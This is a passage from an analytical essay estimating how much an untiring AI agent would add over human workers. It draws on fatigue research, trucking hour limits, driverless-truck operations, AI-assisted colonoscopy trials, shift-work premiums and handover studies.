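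Breast screening seems a good place to look for the same effect, because readers examine one set of X-ray images after another and fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. In England two readers examine every woman's images, usually working through each batch in the same order. If both readers became less attentive towards the end of a batch, they would do so on the same women's images.

In a trial published in 2016, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether two readers would find more cancers if they read the same batch of mammograms in different orders. The two readers should then have been at their weakest on different women's mammograms. The trial randomly assigned batches from almost 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres to be read in the same order or in different orders. Readers found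 cancer in 0.88% of women when the order differed and 0.87% when it was the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This result alone doesn't prove that readers stayed alert, because changing the order would also make no difference if their lapses came at random. So in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined how the 360 readers' accuracy changed as they worked through their batches. They found no vigilance decrement. As readers went on, they got faster and raised fewer false alarms, while the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly.

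This result is strong because it comes from experts doing their normal work on a very large number of cases, but it does not cover every kind of watch. The experts set their own pace, have to make a decision about every image, and can take breaks between batches. None of these conditions applied to Mackworth's volunteers, and none apply to a guard watching a bank of screens at 4 a.m.

### More sleep for workers in Chennai

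If sleep loss reduces output, giving tired workers more sleep should raise it. Bessone and colleagues tested this in Chennai, India, in *The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor* (2021). They hired 452 low-income adults for a month of data-entry work and measured their sleep with wrist monitors. At the start, participants slept only about 5.5 hours a night, although they spent eight hours in bed.

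Some participants received advice, encouragement and items such as eye shades and earplugs. For three weeks they slept an average of 27 minutes more per night. Their productivity, cognitive test scores and well-being did not detectably improve, although experts the researchers had asked in advance expected clear gains. They also worked slightly fewer hours because they spent more time in bed.

Short afternoon naps at the workplace raised people's hourly productivity and their scores on attention tests, and nappers reported feeling better. But naps use up working time, so nappers earned less than colleagues who worked straight through, though more than colleagues who had to take a break of the same length.

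The extra half hour of sleep at night may have done little good because it was poor sleep. Noise, heat and mosquitoes interrupt sleep in crowded homes, whereas the nap took place in a quiet room. The participants were still sleeping for only about six hours, so the trial does not show how they would have performed after eight hours of good sleep. But it is a reason to doubt that small changes in sleep have large effects on routine office work.

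### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of Israeli parole hearings, is probably the most widely quoted evidence that tired professionals make worse decisions. It covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose working day was split into three sessions by two meal breaks. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by its end. The rate returned to about 65% after a break.

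The study assumes that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard challenged this in a reply the same year. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

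Andreas Glöckner raised another problem in 2016, in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took about seven minutes on average, and refusals about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end each session with short cases, which are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this habit alone could produce a large part of the apparent decline in favourable rulings.

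The cases weren't assigned at random, so we can't tell from the data how much of the effect is real. The drop from 65% to nearly zero is also far larger than any effect in the better-controlled studies of fatigue, which is another reason to doubt it. The study should carry very little weight in an estimate of human stamina.

### Why lapses in the laboratory exaggerate lost output

A lapse takes little time. If a sleepy person lapses 15 times during a ten-minute reaction test and loses two seconds each time, the total loss is 30 seconds, or 5% of the test, even though the person might be lapsing several times as often as when rested. Someone reconciling accounts would lose a similar share at most, and could make up some of it by working faster afterwards.

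Most jobs also let people do the hard work when they feel alert and leave routine tasks, such as filing, for when they are tired. A reaction test is deliberately dull and doesn't allow this, because the next signal appears whether or not the person is ready. Ordinary work has interruptions much like Mackworth's telephone call, such as a colleague's question or a change of task. Colleagues also catch one another's errors, as the second reader does in breast screening.

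Other considerations support a larger estimate. Laboratory volunteers are mostly young and healthy, and they go home after a few weeks. A 55-year-old who has worked rotating shifts for 20 years may cope much worse. Some jobs, such as driving at night or watching a control panel, also closely resemble the laboratory test.

For routine work at night, stamina is probably between 0.9 and 1.0. The munition workers on alternating shifts support the top of that range, and the tracking scores after 24 hours awake support the bottom. If a full-time employee did all of her work at night, which few people do, using 0.9 instead of 1.0 would raise an untiring agent's advantage over her from 4.2 to 4.7.

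### Rare and costly mistakes

Average output can leave out most of the damage from fatigue, because the output identity values spoiled work at zero. A wrong drug dose or a missed railway signal is worth far less than zero.

Suppose a worker checks safety certificates, each check is worth $10, and one in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs $5,000. Mistakes cost an average of $5 per check, leaving a net value of $5. If mistakes become 30% more frequent at night, in line with the rise in accidents on night shifts, their average cost rises to $6.50 per check and the net value falls to $3.50. The work is then worth 30% less, although the share of correct checks has fallen only from 99.9% to 99.87%.

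Real accidents show the same contrast between ordinary performance and rare failure. Tewari and colleagues cite a survey of 2,737 newly qualified American doctors. Their odds of crashing on the drive home were 2.3 times as high after a shift of more than 24 hours as after a shorter one. Nearly all of them still got home safely, and a measure of average performance, such as driving time, would probably have differed little.

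An agent that kept a rested person's error rate all night would therefore be worth most where a single mistake is very expensive. Employers in those fields also most need to be sure that the agent is as capable as a rested person, because one that makes serious errors slightly more often can lose more money than it saves by not tiring. In the certificate example, an agent with an error rate 30% above the rested person's would be no better than the tired night worker, and it would make those extra errors in the daytime too.

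## What do driverless trucks and AI-assisted colonoscopy show about not tiring?

Long-haul trucking and colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, come close to a direct test of endurance. In each job, a machine does the same narrow task as a person, either steering a truck down a highway or spotting small growths on a screen. Truck drivers must by law stop after a set number of hours, to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Doctors work through the day and may find fewer growths towards the end. Neither comparison is perfect, since driverless trucks still handle bad weather worse than people do, and the colonoscopy software only advises a doctor, who can still get tired.

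### Legal limits on driving hours

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) limits how long American truckers can drive. According to its *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver can drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. Meals and waiting count toward the 14 hours. The driver must take a half-hour break from driving after eight hours at the wheel, and then needs ten consecutive hours off at the end of the shift before driving again.

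Drivers also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight, though taking 34 hours off in a row restarts the count. The 14 hours and the ten hours off add up to a full day. The National Academies note that FMCSA moved to a 24-hour cycle to keep drivers in step with the body clock.

European limits are tighter. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) allows nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours twice a week, and 56 hours a week. Drivers may not drive more than 90 hours in any two weeks, must stop for 45 minutes after every 4.5 hours of driving, and should normally rest for 11 hours a day (European Labour Authority, 2023). They can cut the daily rest to nine hours up to three times a week (EU Monitor). Loading, cleaning and waiting with the vehicle count towards a separate limit, an average working week of 48 hours (European Union, *Employing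 road transport workers*).

Japan had no cap on truckers' overtime until April 2024. The cap is now 960 hours a year, compared with 720 in most other jobs, according to slides from the White Logistics Movement, an official campaign to improve working conditions in freight. At the same time, the government cut the standard limit on a driver's total time on duty, including breaks, from 3,516 hours a year to 3,300.

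The table gives the hours factor for a driverless truck compared with a driver who works as long as the law allows.

| Place | Limit | Hours a week | Hours factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 hours on duty in seven days | 60 | 2.8 |
| European Union | 48-hour average working week | 48 | 3.5 |
| Japan | 3,300 hours on duty a year, breaks included | 63 | 2.7 |

All three are lower than the 4.2 for a 40-hour week, because truckers can legally work much longer than most people. The American figure would be even lower for drivers who fully use the 34-hour restart.

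### Japan's overtime cap and its freight

Japan's reform seems a good test of how much freight a country loses when its drivers work less. Officials predicted that, without countermeasures, the country would lack about 14% of the truck capacity it needed in 2024, or 400 million tonnes of freight, and 34%, or 900 million tonnes, by 2030.

The 14% shortage mostly did not appear. *2030年度に想定される輸送力不足への対応方針*, the Japanese transport ministry's plan for future shortages, credits measures by government and industry. But it reports that demand for trucking fell by about 12%, from 2.84 billion tonnes in 2019 to 2.51 billion in 2024. A fall that size could have offset most of the predicted loss of capacity, so we can't tell from the outcome how much capacity the cap removed. The ministry now expects a shortage of between 7% and 25% in 2030 without further measures, depending mainly on demand.

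Kojima (2026) reports in *物流2024年問題の現状と課題*, a trade report on the effects of the cap, that drivers' average time on duty per run fell by about 40 minutes between the 2020 and 2024 surveys. Driving time fell by about 50 minutes, while time spent waiting and loading fell by only one minute. Trucking companies could not make their customers load faster, so they cut driving time, the part of the day that earns them money, partly by using expressways more.

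MLIT estimates that shorter waits and faster loading could add 7.5 points to freight capacity by 2030, measured against 2024 volumes. A driverless truck could keep working after a three-hour wait at a warehouse, but it would still lose those three hours.

### A 1,000-mile trip

Driving 1,000 miles at a steady 60 miles per hour takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. Under American rules, a solo driver can cover 660 miles in 11 hours of driving, with a half-hour break. The driver then rests for ten hours and covers the remaining 340 miles in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

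Some trucking companies put two drivers in one truck, and one sleeps in a berth behind the seats while the other drives. On this trip, they could stay within the limits by changing places three times. The table includes five minutes for each change but no time for fueling, traffic or loading.

| Who drives | Breaks, rest and changes | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| One driver, European rules | 12 h 30 min | 29 h 10 min |
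| One driver, American rules | 10 h 30 min | 27 h 10 min |
| Two drivers, American rules | 15 min | 16 h 55 min |
| Driverless truck | none | 16 h 40 min |

The driverless truck arrives ten and a half hours before the solo driver but only 15 minutes before the team. A company that needs the speed can already get nearly all of it by hiring a second driver, so on this trip the truck's ability to go without rest is worth at most about what that driver costs. The truck also saves the first driver's wage, but it would do that even if it had to park for ten hours every night.

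A driverless truck has a larger advantage over a whole week. Two drivers can be on duty for up to 120 hours combined, while a truck that never stopped would run for 168 hours, or 1.4 times as long.

Aurora (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says its system can cut transit times "nearly in half" on its route of roughly 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix by doing without rest breaks. By the arithmetic above, the saving on that route is 39%. The saving depends heavily on distance. It rises to 47% on a 700-mile trip, which is slightly too long for one day's driving. A solo driver can legally finish a 600-mile trip in one shift, so the machine saves only the half-hour break, or about 5%.

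Aurora told shareholders that drivers find it hard to complete the 600-mile run from Fort Worth to El Paso in a single day, according to Trucking Dive. Ten hours of driving leaves one hour for traffic, and if delays take longer than that, the freight arrives about ten hours late. A driverless truck that can continue through the night would arrive one hour late. This reliability may matter to customers as much as the average time saved.

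### Driverless freight in 2026

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. The trucks didn't need sleep, but they drove only during the day until Aurora cleared them for night driving in a later software release. By February 2026 the company had cleared ten routes, connecting five pairs of cities in Texas and Arizona.

Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), and the freight company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks that use its system. Aurora started selling a second generation of trucks in late August. In February, it had said it expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks running by the end of the year. That forecast comes from a company that lost $816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*.

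Other companies are further behind. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak AI planned to launch by the end of 2026 and had completed 93% of its long-haul safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe enough to run without a person on board. Volvo and its partners have started a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

California gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test autonomous trucks in August. A few days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the state's rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A court could therefore still keep these trucks off the road in the most populous state, however well they drive.

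### How many hours a day the trucks run

The trucks hauling freight for Werner, one of Aurora's customers, averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, according to AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*, an investment site's summary of Aurora's results. At 60 miles per hour, they would drive about nine and a half hours a day. A solo driver at the 60-hour weekly limit averages 8.6 hours a day on duty, so these trucks ran for about 1.1 times as long as one person legally could, and stood still for about 14 hours a day.

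Aurora's mileage totals suggest that the fleet as a whole drove much less without a human driver. Trucking Dive counted five driverless trucks in regular service in autumn 2025, when Aurora's total passed 100,000 miles. By January 2026 the total was 250,000. If the same five trucks drove the extra 150,000 miles, each averaged 7,500 to 10,000 miles a month, or between four and five and a half hours a day. If Aurora added trucks during those months, the average was lower. The totals exclude any supervised miles, so the trucks may have driven more than this.

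Some of the idle time is due to bad weather, which Aurora says constrained driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. If the trucks had parked for all of that time, they could have run for at most 101 hours a week, or 1.7 times a solo driver's hours instead of 2.8 times. Software released in February 2026 can handle rain, fog and heavy wind, which should help a lot. American rules, by contrast, let human drivers drive for up to two extra hours when they run into unexpectedly bad conditions.

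Trucks also have to stop for fuel, brake and tyre inspections, and loading, whoever is driving. If loading and unloading take two hours each, the driverless truck's time saving on the 1,000-mile trip falls from 39% to 34%. Aurora's trucks had only begun delivering directly to customers' sites in February 2026, and those deliveries were still supervised.

Warehouse opening hours can take away even more of the time saved. A driverless truck that leaves at 8 a.m. finishes the 1,000 miles at 12:40 the next morning, ignoring time zones. If the warehouse opens at 8 a.m., the truck waits for more than seven hours. The solo driver arrives at 11:10 a.m., so the driverless truck's freight can be unloaded only about three hours sooner. To gain the full ten and a half hours, the customer would need people or machines to unload at night.

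### Does adenoma detection fall during the day?

An adenoma is a benign growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors remove adenomas during a colonoscopy, and hospitals judge how well they do this by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that each additional percentage point in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing before the patient's next scheduled examination.

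The detection rate is useful for measuring stamina because doctors repeat the same examination many times a day. In one study that Lu and colleagues cite, doctors who worked a full day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning patients and 21.0% of afternoon patients. If we treat the morning rate as the doctors' rested rate and assume that half the patients were seen in the morning, their stamina over the whole day was 0.90.

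Other studies find no decline. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* found no drop in polyp detection over the day, even in evening sessions. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites a study of more than 100,000 screening examinations in which doctors were 1.14 times as likely to find advanced growths in the afternoon as in the morning.

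Some of the disagreement may come from shift patterns. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* cites a 2018 meta-analysis on whether doctors worked all day or only in the afternoon. A doctor who starts at 1 p.m. is fresh, so in a hospital with half-day shifts, doctors may be no more tired in the afternoon than in the morning. Patients who book early appointments may also be older or healthier than those who come later.

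### The Wuhan trials

Lu and colleagues tested whether AI could remove the decline. They combined two randomised trials, covering 1,780 patients, at a hospital in Wuhan, China. Some doctors worked unassisted, and others had one or both of two AI systems. The first system marked suspected growths on the screen. The second monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the camera, because doctors do most of the searching on the way out and see less of the bowel wall if they hurry.

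They compared the early part of each half-day (8 to 11 a.m. and 1 to 3 p.m.) with the late part (11 a.m. to 1 p.m. and 3 to 5 p.m.).

| Group | Detection rate, early | Detection rate, late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Marks growths only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Monitors speed only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both systems | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| All AI groups together | 23.0% | 22.1% |

Unassisted doctors found adenomas less than half as often late in a session as early in it, while the rate with AI barely changed. But AI also raised detection by 9.2 points early in the session, when doctors had little reason to be tired, so that part of the benefit comes from capability. Late in the session AI added 16.4 points, and only the 7.1 points beyond the early gain can be due to endurance.

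Doctors who had only the software that marks growths declined about as much as those with no help, even though the software examines every frame the same way at noon as at 8 a.m. The decline disappeared only in the groups whose speed the AI monitored. Perhaps doctors rushed at the end of a session, and the software could not mark growths that never came into view.

Rushing can't be the whole explanation, though. Withdrawal took 8.2 minutes on average early in the session and 7.8 minutes late, only slightly less. Even among unassisted examinations with a withdrawal of at least six minutes, the detection rate fell from 17.5% to 7.1%. Chance could also explain some of the contrast between the two systems, because only 102 patients had a late examination with the marking system alone.

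The decline without AI is also suspiciously large. In the last hour before lunch and the last hour of the afternoon, doctors found adenomas in 2 of 121 patients without AI and in 45 of 215 with it. Nothing in the studies of long shifts and night work suggests that a few hours of skilled work can make people this much worse. The trials assigned the AI at random but not the time of day, and late patients were slightly younger and less likely to have come for routine screening. Lu and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but there may have been others.

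### Later studies disagree

*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports a Danish trial of a commercial system that marks growths. The trial studied 795 patients at four hospitals that alternated between two weeks with the AI and two weeks without it. Without AI, the adenoma detection rate was 46.7% up to noon and 46.3% afterwards, so there was almost no decline for the AI to offset. With AI, the rate was 57.7% up to noon and 61.9% afterwards.

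A Montreal study found the opposite pattern. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 examinations by their place in the doctor's daily schedule. Unassisted doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients and 40.9% of later ones. Doctors with AI found them in 49.9% of their first three patients but only 39.9% of later ones, so the software showed no benefit after the first three patients.

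The table shows how many percentage points the AI added to the detection rate early and late in each study. The difference between the two is the part that endurance could explain. The margins are rough 95% ranges calculated from the published results and are not adjusted for differences between patients.

| Study | AI adds, early | AI adds, late | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Wuhan | 9.2 | 16.4 | +7.1 | ±7 |
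| Lagström and colleagues, Denmark | 11.0 | 15.6 | +4.6 | ±14 |
| Huang and colleagues, Montreal | 10.5 | −1.0 | −11.5 | ±12 |

The early benefit is similar in all three places, at 9 to 11 points, even though the patients differed greatly. The Wuhan patients averaged about 49 years old. The Danish patients averaged about 64, and many had already tested positive for blood in their stool, which probably explains why the examiners there, mostly nurses, found so many more adenomas.

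The endurance effect is positive in two studies and negative in the third, and none of the three measures it precisely. The Wuhan result is barely larger than its margin of error. The Danish trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction, and the Montreal study is a conference abstract with a result about as uncertain as Wuhan's. Most of the evidence that AI improves colonoscopy is therefore about capability.

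Huang and colleagues suspect that doctors stop responding to the software's alerts after seeing too many of them. That would make sense, because the software only flags a patch of bowel, and the doctor still has to steer the camera and decide whether to look more closely. The software's ability to keep producing alerts doesn't help if the doctor tires of them. Based on the Montreal figures, bringing in a fresh doctor after the third patient would raise detection by about ten points with the AI on and make no difference with it off.

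## If firms can already run night shifts, what does a worker who never stops add?

Hospitals, refineries and call centres that already run day and night would gain no operating hours from an agent that never tires. Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for holidays and sick leave. In these workplaces, the 4.9 would measure how many people the agent replaces rather than any extra output.

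Night shifts can replace a worker who never stops wherever work divides neatly between people. Someone who rings a call centre at 3 a.m. doesn't care whether the person answering was also there at 3 p.m. For work like this, endurance can only save money. The saving is the extra amount a firm pays for a relay of people instead of one worker who never stops, assuming the same basic wage.

### The cost of a relay

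Suppose a firm pays 10% extra for the 128 hours a week that fall outside a standard 40-hour week. Its average hourly wage is then 7.6% above the basic rate. If handovers also take 15 minutes of every eight-hour shift, the firm pays for 8 hours and gets 7.75 hours of useful work, which raises the cost of each useful hour by another 3.2%. Round-the-clock cover by people therefore costs about 11% more per useful hour than an untiring worker paid the basic rate.

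Measured premiums for shift work vary a lot. *The Shift Premium* (Desiere and Walter, 2023) found that in 2018, among employees who received extra pay for shift work, it ranged from 4.9% of gross wages in Italy to 15.3% in Greece. The US government's personnel office sets the premium for federal staff on hourly wages at 7.5% for evening shifts and 10% for night shifts. *Macroeconomic Implications of Variation in the Workweek of Capital* (Shapiro, 1996) puts the premium for night work at 25% or more.

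Pay records can understate the pay people need to work at night, because people who take these jobs often have worse alternatives and would earn less at any hour. Desiere and Walter avoided this problem with an experiment in which they asked 4,619 people, mostly Belgian shift workers, to choose between a nine-to-five job at €15 an hour and a shift job at a random wage between €12 and €20. The median respondent wanted 4% more for a fixed morning shift, 24% more for evenings, 36% more for nights and 22% more for shifts that rotated on a known schedule.

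An employer could probably pay less than that, since it only has to attract the people who mind the shifts least. A quarter of the respondents preferred rotating shifts to the day job once the premium passed 12%. But none of the jobs in the experiment involved weekends, which a round-the-clock employer also has to cover.

*From Emails to EMR* (2025) gives handover times estimated by staff who care for seriously ill patients at a cancer centre. They estimated 3.0 minutes per patient when they handed over by email and 1.71 minutes after switching to a structured format. For ten patients, that is 30 or 17 minutes a shift, so the assumed 15 minutes was slightly low.

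The table shows how much more a relay costs per useful hour than an untiring worker on the basic wage.

| Source of the premium | Wages alone | With 17-minute handovers | With 30-minute handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian pay records | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| US federal hourly staff | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Greek pay records | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| Shapiro's 25%, on all 128 hours | 19% | 23% | 27% |
| Belgian median for rotating shifts | 22% | 27% | 30% |

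The federal row excludes extra weekend pay, and the Italian and Greek rows apply the average shift worker's premium to a round-the-clock crew. If people also worked at 90% of their rested pace all night, the low end of the earlier estimate, costs would rise by about another 3%. The figures also exclude the cost of hiring and training four or five people instead of one, which could be large in jobs that take years to learn.

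So for divisible work that already runs around the clock, endurance is worth a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Across a whole economy, shift premiums are a very small share of pay, partly because few people work at night. *A Look at Supplemental Pay*, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2009, reports that shift differentials made up 0.37% of cash pay, so agents that eliminated them all would have saved American employers less than half a cent per dollar of pay.

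### Why most firms close at night

*The Twenty-four Hour Economy or Rolled-up Sidewalks* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 2026) reports that only about 10% of employees in American surveys between 1973 and 2004 were at work between midnight and 5 a.m. Economists long found idle machinery puzzling. The young Alfred Marshall wrote that a factory owner suffers a loss for every hour his "untiring machinery" stands still, so he recommended shift work.

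Robin Marris interviewed British plant managers for a 1964 book and found that leaving machines idle was often the cheapest choice. Winston (1984) explains in *The Utilization of Capital in Developing Countries* that running a plant for longer spreads the cost of buildings and machines over more output, but it means paying people more to work at unpopular hours. Betancourt and Clague developed the same idea, arguing that the number of shifts is largely an economic decision.

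Nikiforos (2012), in *The (Normal) Rate of Capacity Utilization at the Firm Level*, gives a formula for the choice. Suppose a firm moves from one shift to two but makes the same amount. It needs half as many machines, which saves half its capital costs. Half its workers now earn the premium, which adds half the wage bill multiplied by that premium. The second shift therefore pays if

shift premium < capital costs ÷ labour costs

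This assumes that machines wear out no faster when they run for longer, and that a large plant on one shift has no cost advantage over a small plant on two.

An accounting firm that spends $90 on staff for every $10 on offices and computers should open in the evening only if the wage premium for evening work is below 11%. A chemical works that spends equally on equipment and labour could pay its second shift double. Most office work has costs closer to the accounting firm's, so even a modest premium is enough to make an evening shift not worth running.

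Factories with expensive equipment are much more likely to run at night. *Capital Utilization, Growth, Employment, Balance of Payments, and Price Stabilization* (Schydlowsky, 1979) reports that 64% of manufacturing firms in Peru worked a single shift but held only 22% of the capital, while the 20% that worked three shifts held 64%. American factories ran for an average of 97 hours a week between 1974 and 1992, according to Shapiro, so running all 168 hours of the week would have multiplied their operating time by only 1.7.

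A firm staffed by agents would pay no premium at any hour. If it used to open for 40 hours a week and now spread the same output over all 168, it would need only 24% as much equipment. The accounting firm would save 76% of its small capital costs, or about 8% of its total costs. The chemical works would save 38% of its total costs, but only if it had been running a single shift, which plants of that kind have good reason to avoid.

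Even if night labour were cheap, firms would still have other reasons to close at night. Nikiforos repeats the standard example of a pizzeria, which shuts after midnight because hardly anyone wants pizza then. Limited demand affects factories too. Winston describes a plant that makes 400 bicycles a week on one shift. If it makes the same 400 on two shifts, half the plant stands empty and the owner gains nothing. The second shift helps only if the firm can sell more bicycles, or once the old machines need replacing.

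Supervision is another obstacle, especially in small firms. The owner of a small factory may have to be there at night, and Schydlowsky considers that time extremely expensive. Owners could delegate, but some fear that a foreman who learns the whole business will leave and become a competitor. An agent that needs a trusted person watching it overnight would not solve this problem.

Workers' preferences matter more as incomes rise. Biddle and Hamermesh found that about 15% of American employees were working at 11 p.m. in the 1970s, and that the share fell by about four percentage points over the following 50 years. They argue that people used part of their higher incomes to avoid unpopular hours. The pay premium for working before dawn was three percentage points higher after 2000 than before, which fits that explanation. Untiring agents would have the clearest cost advantage during these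 hours, provided there is useful work to do.

Shops provide some evidence of what opening at night is worth. By 2007 Walmart had more than 2,200 American supercentres open 24 hours a day. In 2015 it began closing some of them from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., but kept restocking shelves overnight. Biddle and Hamermesh report that saving on labour was one of the reasons. The profit on night-time sales at those stores was presumably smaller than the cost of staying open, though we can't tell from the decision how much smaller. If the difference was small, cheaper labour would bring back the longer hours.

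### When a relay is not good enough

The accountant's 120-hour job from the original thought experiment shows when people working in shifts are no longer a good substitute for one worker who never stops. The table assumes three eight-hour shifts a day, including weekends, with part of each shift lost to handover.

| Who does the job | Elapsed time | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|
| One accountant, office hours | 3 weeks | 120 |
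| Relay, 15-minute handovers | 5.2 days | 124 |
| Relay, two-hour handovers | 6.7 days | 160 |
| Relay, four-hour handovers | 10 days | 240 |
| Agent running continuously | 5 days | 120 |

When handovers are short, the relay of accountants is nearly as good as the agent. If each new accountant needs four hours to understand the file, the client must either wait three weeks for one accountant or pay a relay for twice as many hours. The agent avoids that choice, and its advantage grows the longer the work takes to explain.

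A relay is also impossible if only one person can do the work. A firm with a single specialist in an obscure area of tax can't hire others to cover the remaining hours, so an equally capable agent that ran all week would do 4.2 times as much. But the agent could also be copied, and four copies working office hours would do nearly as much. Endurance matters here mainly if copies are expensive to run, or if the work can't be divided because each step depends on the last.

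### What goes wrong when doctors hand over patients

Medicine has the best evidence on handovers. At the end of a shift, a doctor has to pass on everything that matters about each patient, often to someone who has never met them. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that the night doctor is also responsible for more patients and gets less supervision from senior staff.

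I-PASS is a method for making handoffs between shifts more reliable. The outgoing doctor explains how ill the patient is, summarises the case, and says what needs doing and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer and her colleagues introduced the method in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%.

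Those figures measure the benefit of improving handovers, not of eliminating them. If better handovers caused the whole improvement, poor ones had caused at least 23% of errors, and eliminating handovers could have prevented more. But the study compared the periods before and after the change, so other improvements in the hospitals may account for some of the drop.

*Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* found much less harm among older Americans in hospital, using national records from 2011 to 2016. American hospital doctors typically work several days in a row and then pass their patients to a colleague, so a patient admitted late in that run is more likely to change doctors. These patients were no more likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted early in the run. Among the most severely ill, deaths were slightly more common in those admitted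 late, but that result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

Both studies can be right, because most handover mistakes don't kill anyone, and the second study covered experienced doctors who changed over every few days, whereas trainees may change over every night. Better software also makes human handovers safer. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool halved communication errors. The advantage of an agent that never hands over will shrink if tools like this spread.

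### Longer shifts or more handovers?

Hospitals can reduce handovers by making doctors work longer, but this tires them. American regulators limited trainees' hours to prevent mistakes caused by lack of sleep. *Effect of handoff skills training for students during the medicine clerkship* notes that the limits led to many more handovers. It also cites studies that link changes of doctor with more complications and delayed tests.

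Two large randomised trials compared the alternatives. One, the FIRST trial (Bilimoria and colleagues, 2016, *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*), covered 117 surgical training programmes. Half kept the existing limits on shift length and time off between shifts. The others could ignore those limits, but trainees in both groups still had to average no more than 80 hours a week.

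When trainees were allowed to work longer shifts, 9.1% of patients died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% under the standard rules. Continuity of care did improve, as about 32% of the trainees with flexible hours reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 46% of those under the standard rules.

iCOMPARE repeated the test in 63 programmes for trainees in internal medicine. As *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* explains, it compared how much each group's 30-day death rate changed from the year before the trial. Silber and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, concluded that flexible hours were no worse, by a test that allowed for a difference of up to one percentage point. The result passed only narrowly. With a death rate of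 about 12%, a difference of nearly one point would be serious, so iCOMPARE is weaker evidence of safety than it may sound.

Perhaps the harm from tired doctors and the benefit of fewer handovers roughly cancelled out, in which case a worker who never tires and never hands over could avoid two substantial harms at once. Or perhaps both effects were small because nurses and senior doctors caught most of the mistakes, in which case such a worker would add little. Neither trial included a group that was both rested and free of handovers, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

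### Passing work across time zones

Software companies with offices on several continents can try to avoid night work. Programmers in India finish for the day and pass their work to colleagues in Europe, who later pass it to California. People in the industry call this "follow the sun". In principle, three offices could finish a job in a third of the days one office would need.

Work spread across offices has often been slower than work done in one. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) found that changes to software took about two and a half times as long when people at more than one site worked on them. Those changes also involved more people, and the number of people was closely related to the delay. When offices are in different time zones, a question that would take a minute to answer in person can wait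 a day because the person who knows the answer is asleep.

This was not a test of planned relays, in which each office prepares its work for the next, and communication tools have improved much since 2003. Still, a team hoping to go three times as fast would have to overcome such delays. The delays also suggest that continuity matters more in software than in a call centre, because much of what a programmer knows about an unfinished change is never written down.

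### What is finishing sooner worth?

The best measurements of the value of time come from trade. *Time as a Trade Barrier* (Hummels and Schaur, 2013) studied how firms shipping goods to the United States chose between fast, expensive air freight and slow, cheap sea freight. It estimated that each extra day in transit costs as much as a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1% of the goods' value. If the same rates applied to trucking, the ten and a half hours that a driverless truck could save on a 1,000-mile trip would be worth about $260 to $920 on a $100,000 load.

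These are averages over many kinds of goods, and the value of time probably varies far more in office work. A client who needs accounts for a meeting next month gains almost nothing from having them two weeks early. But if a bank will withdraw a loan unless it sees the accounts within six days, an accountant working alone would finish too late to save the loan, however good she is. A relay would meet the deadline with 15-minute handovers but miss it by most of a day with two-hour handovers.

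## How long can AI agents keep working?

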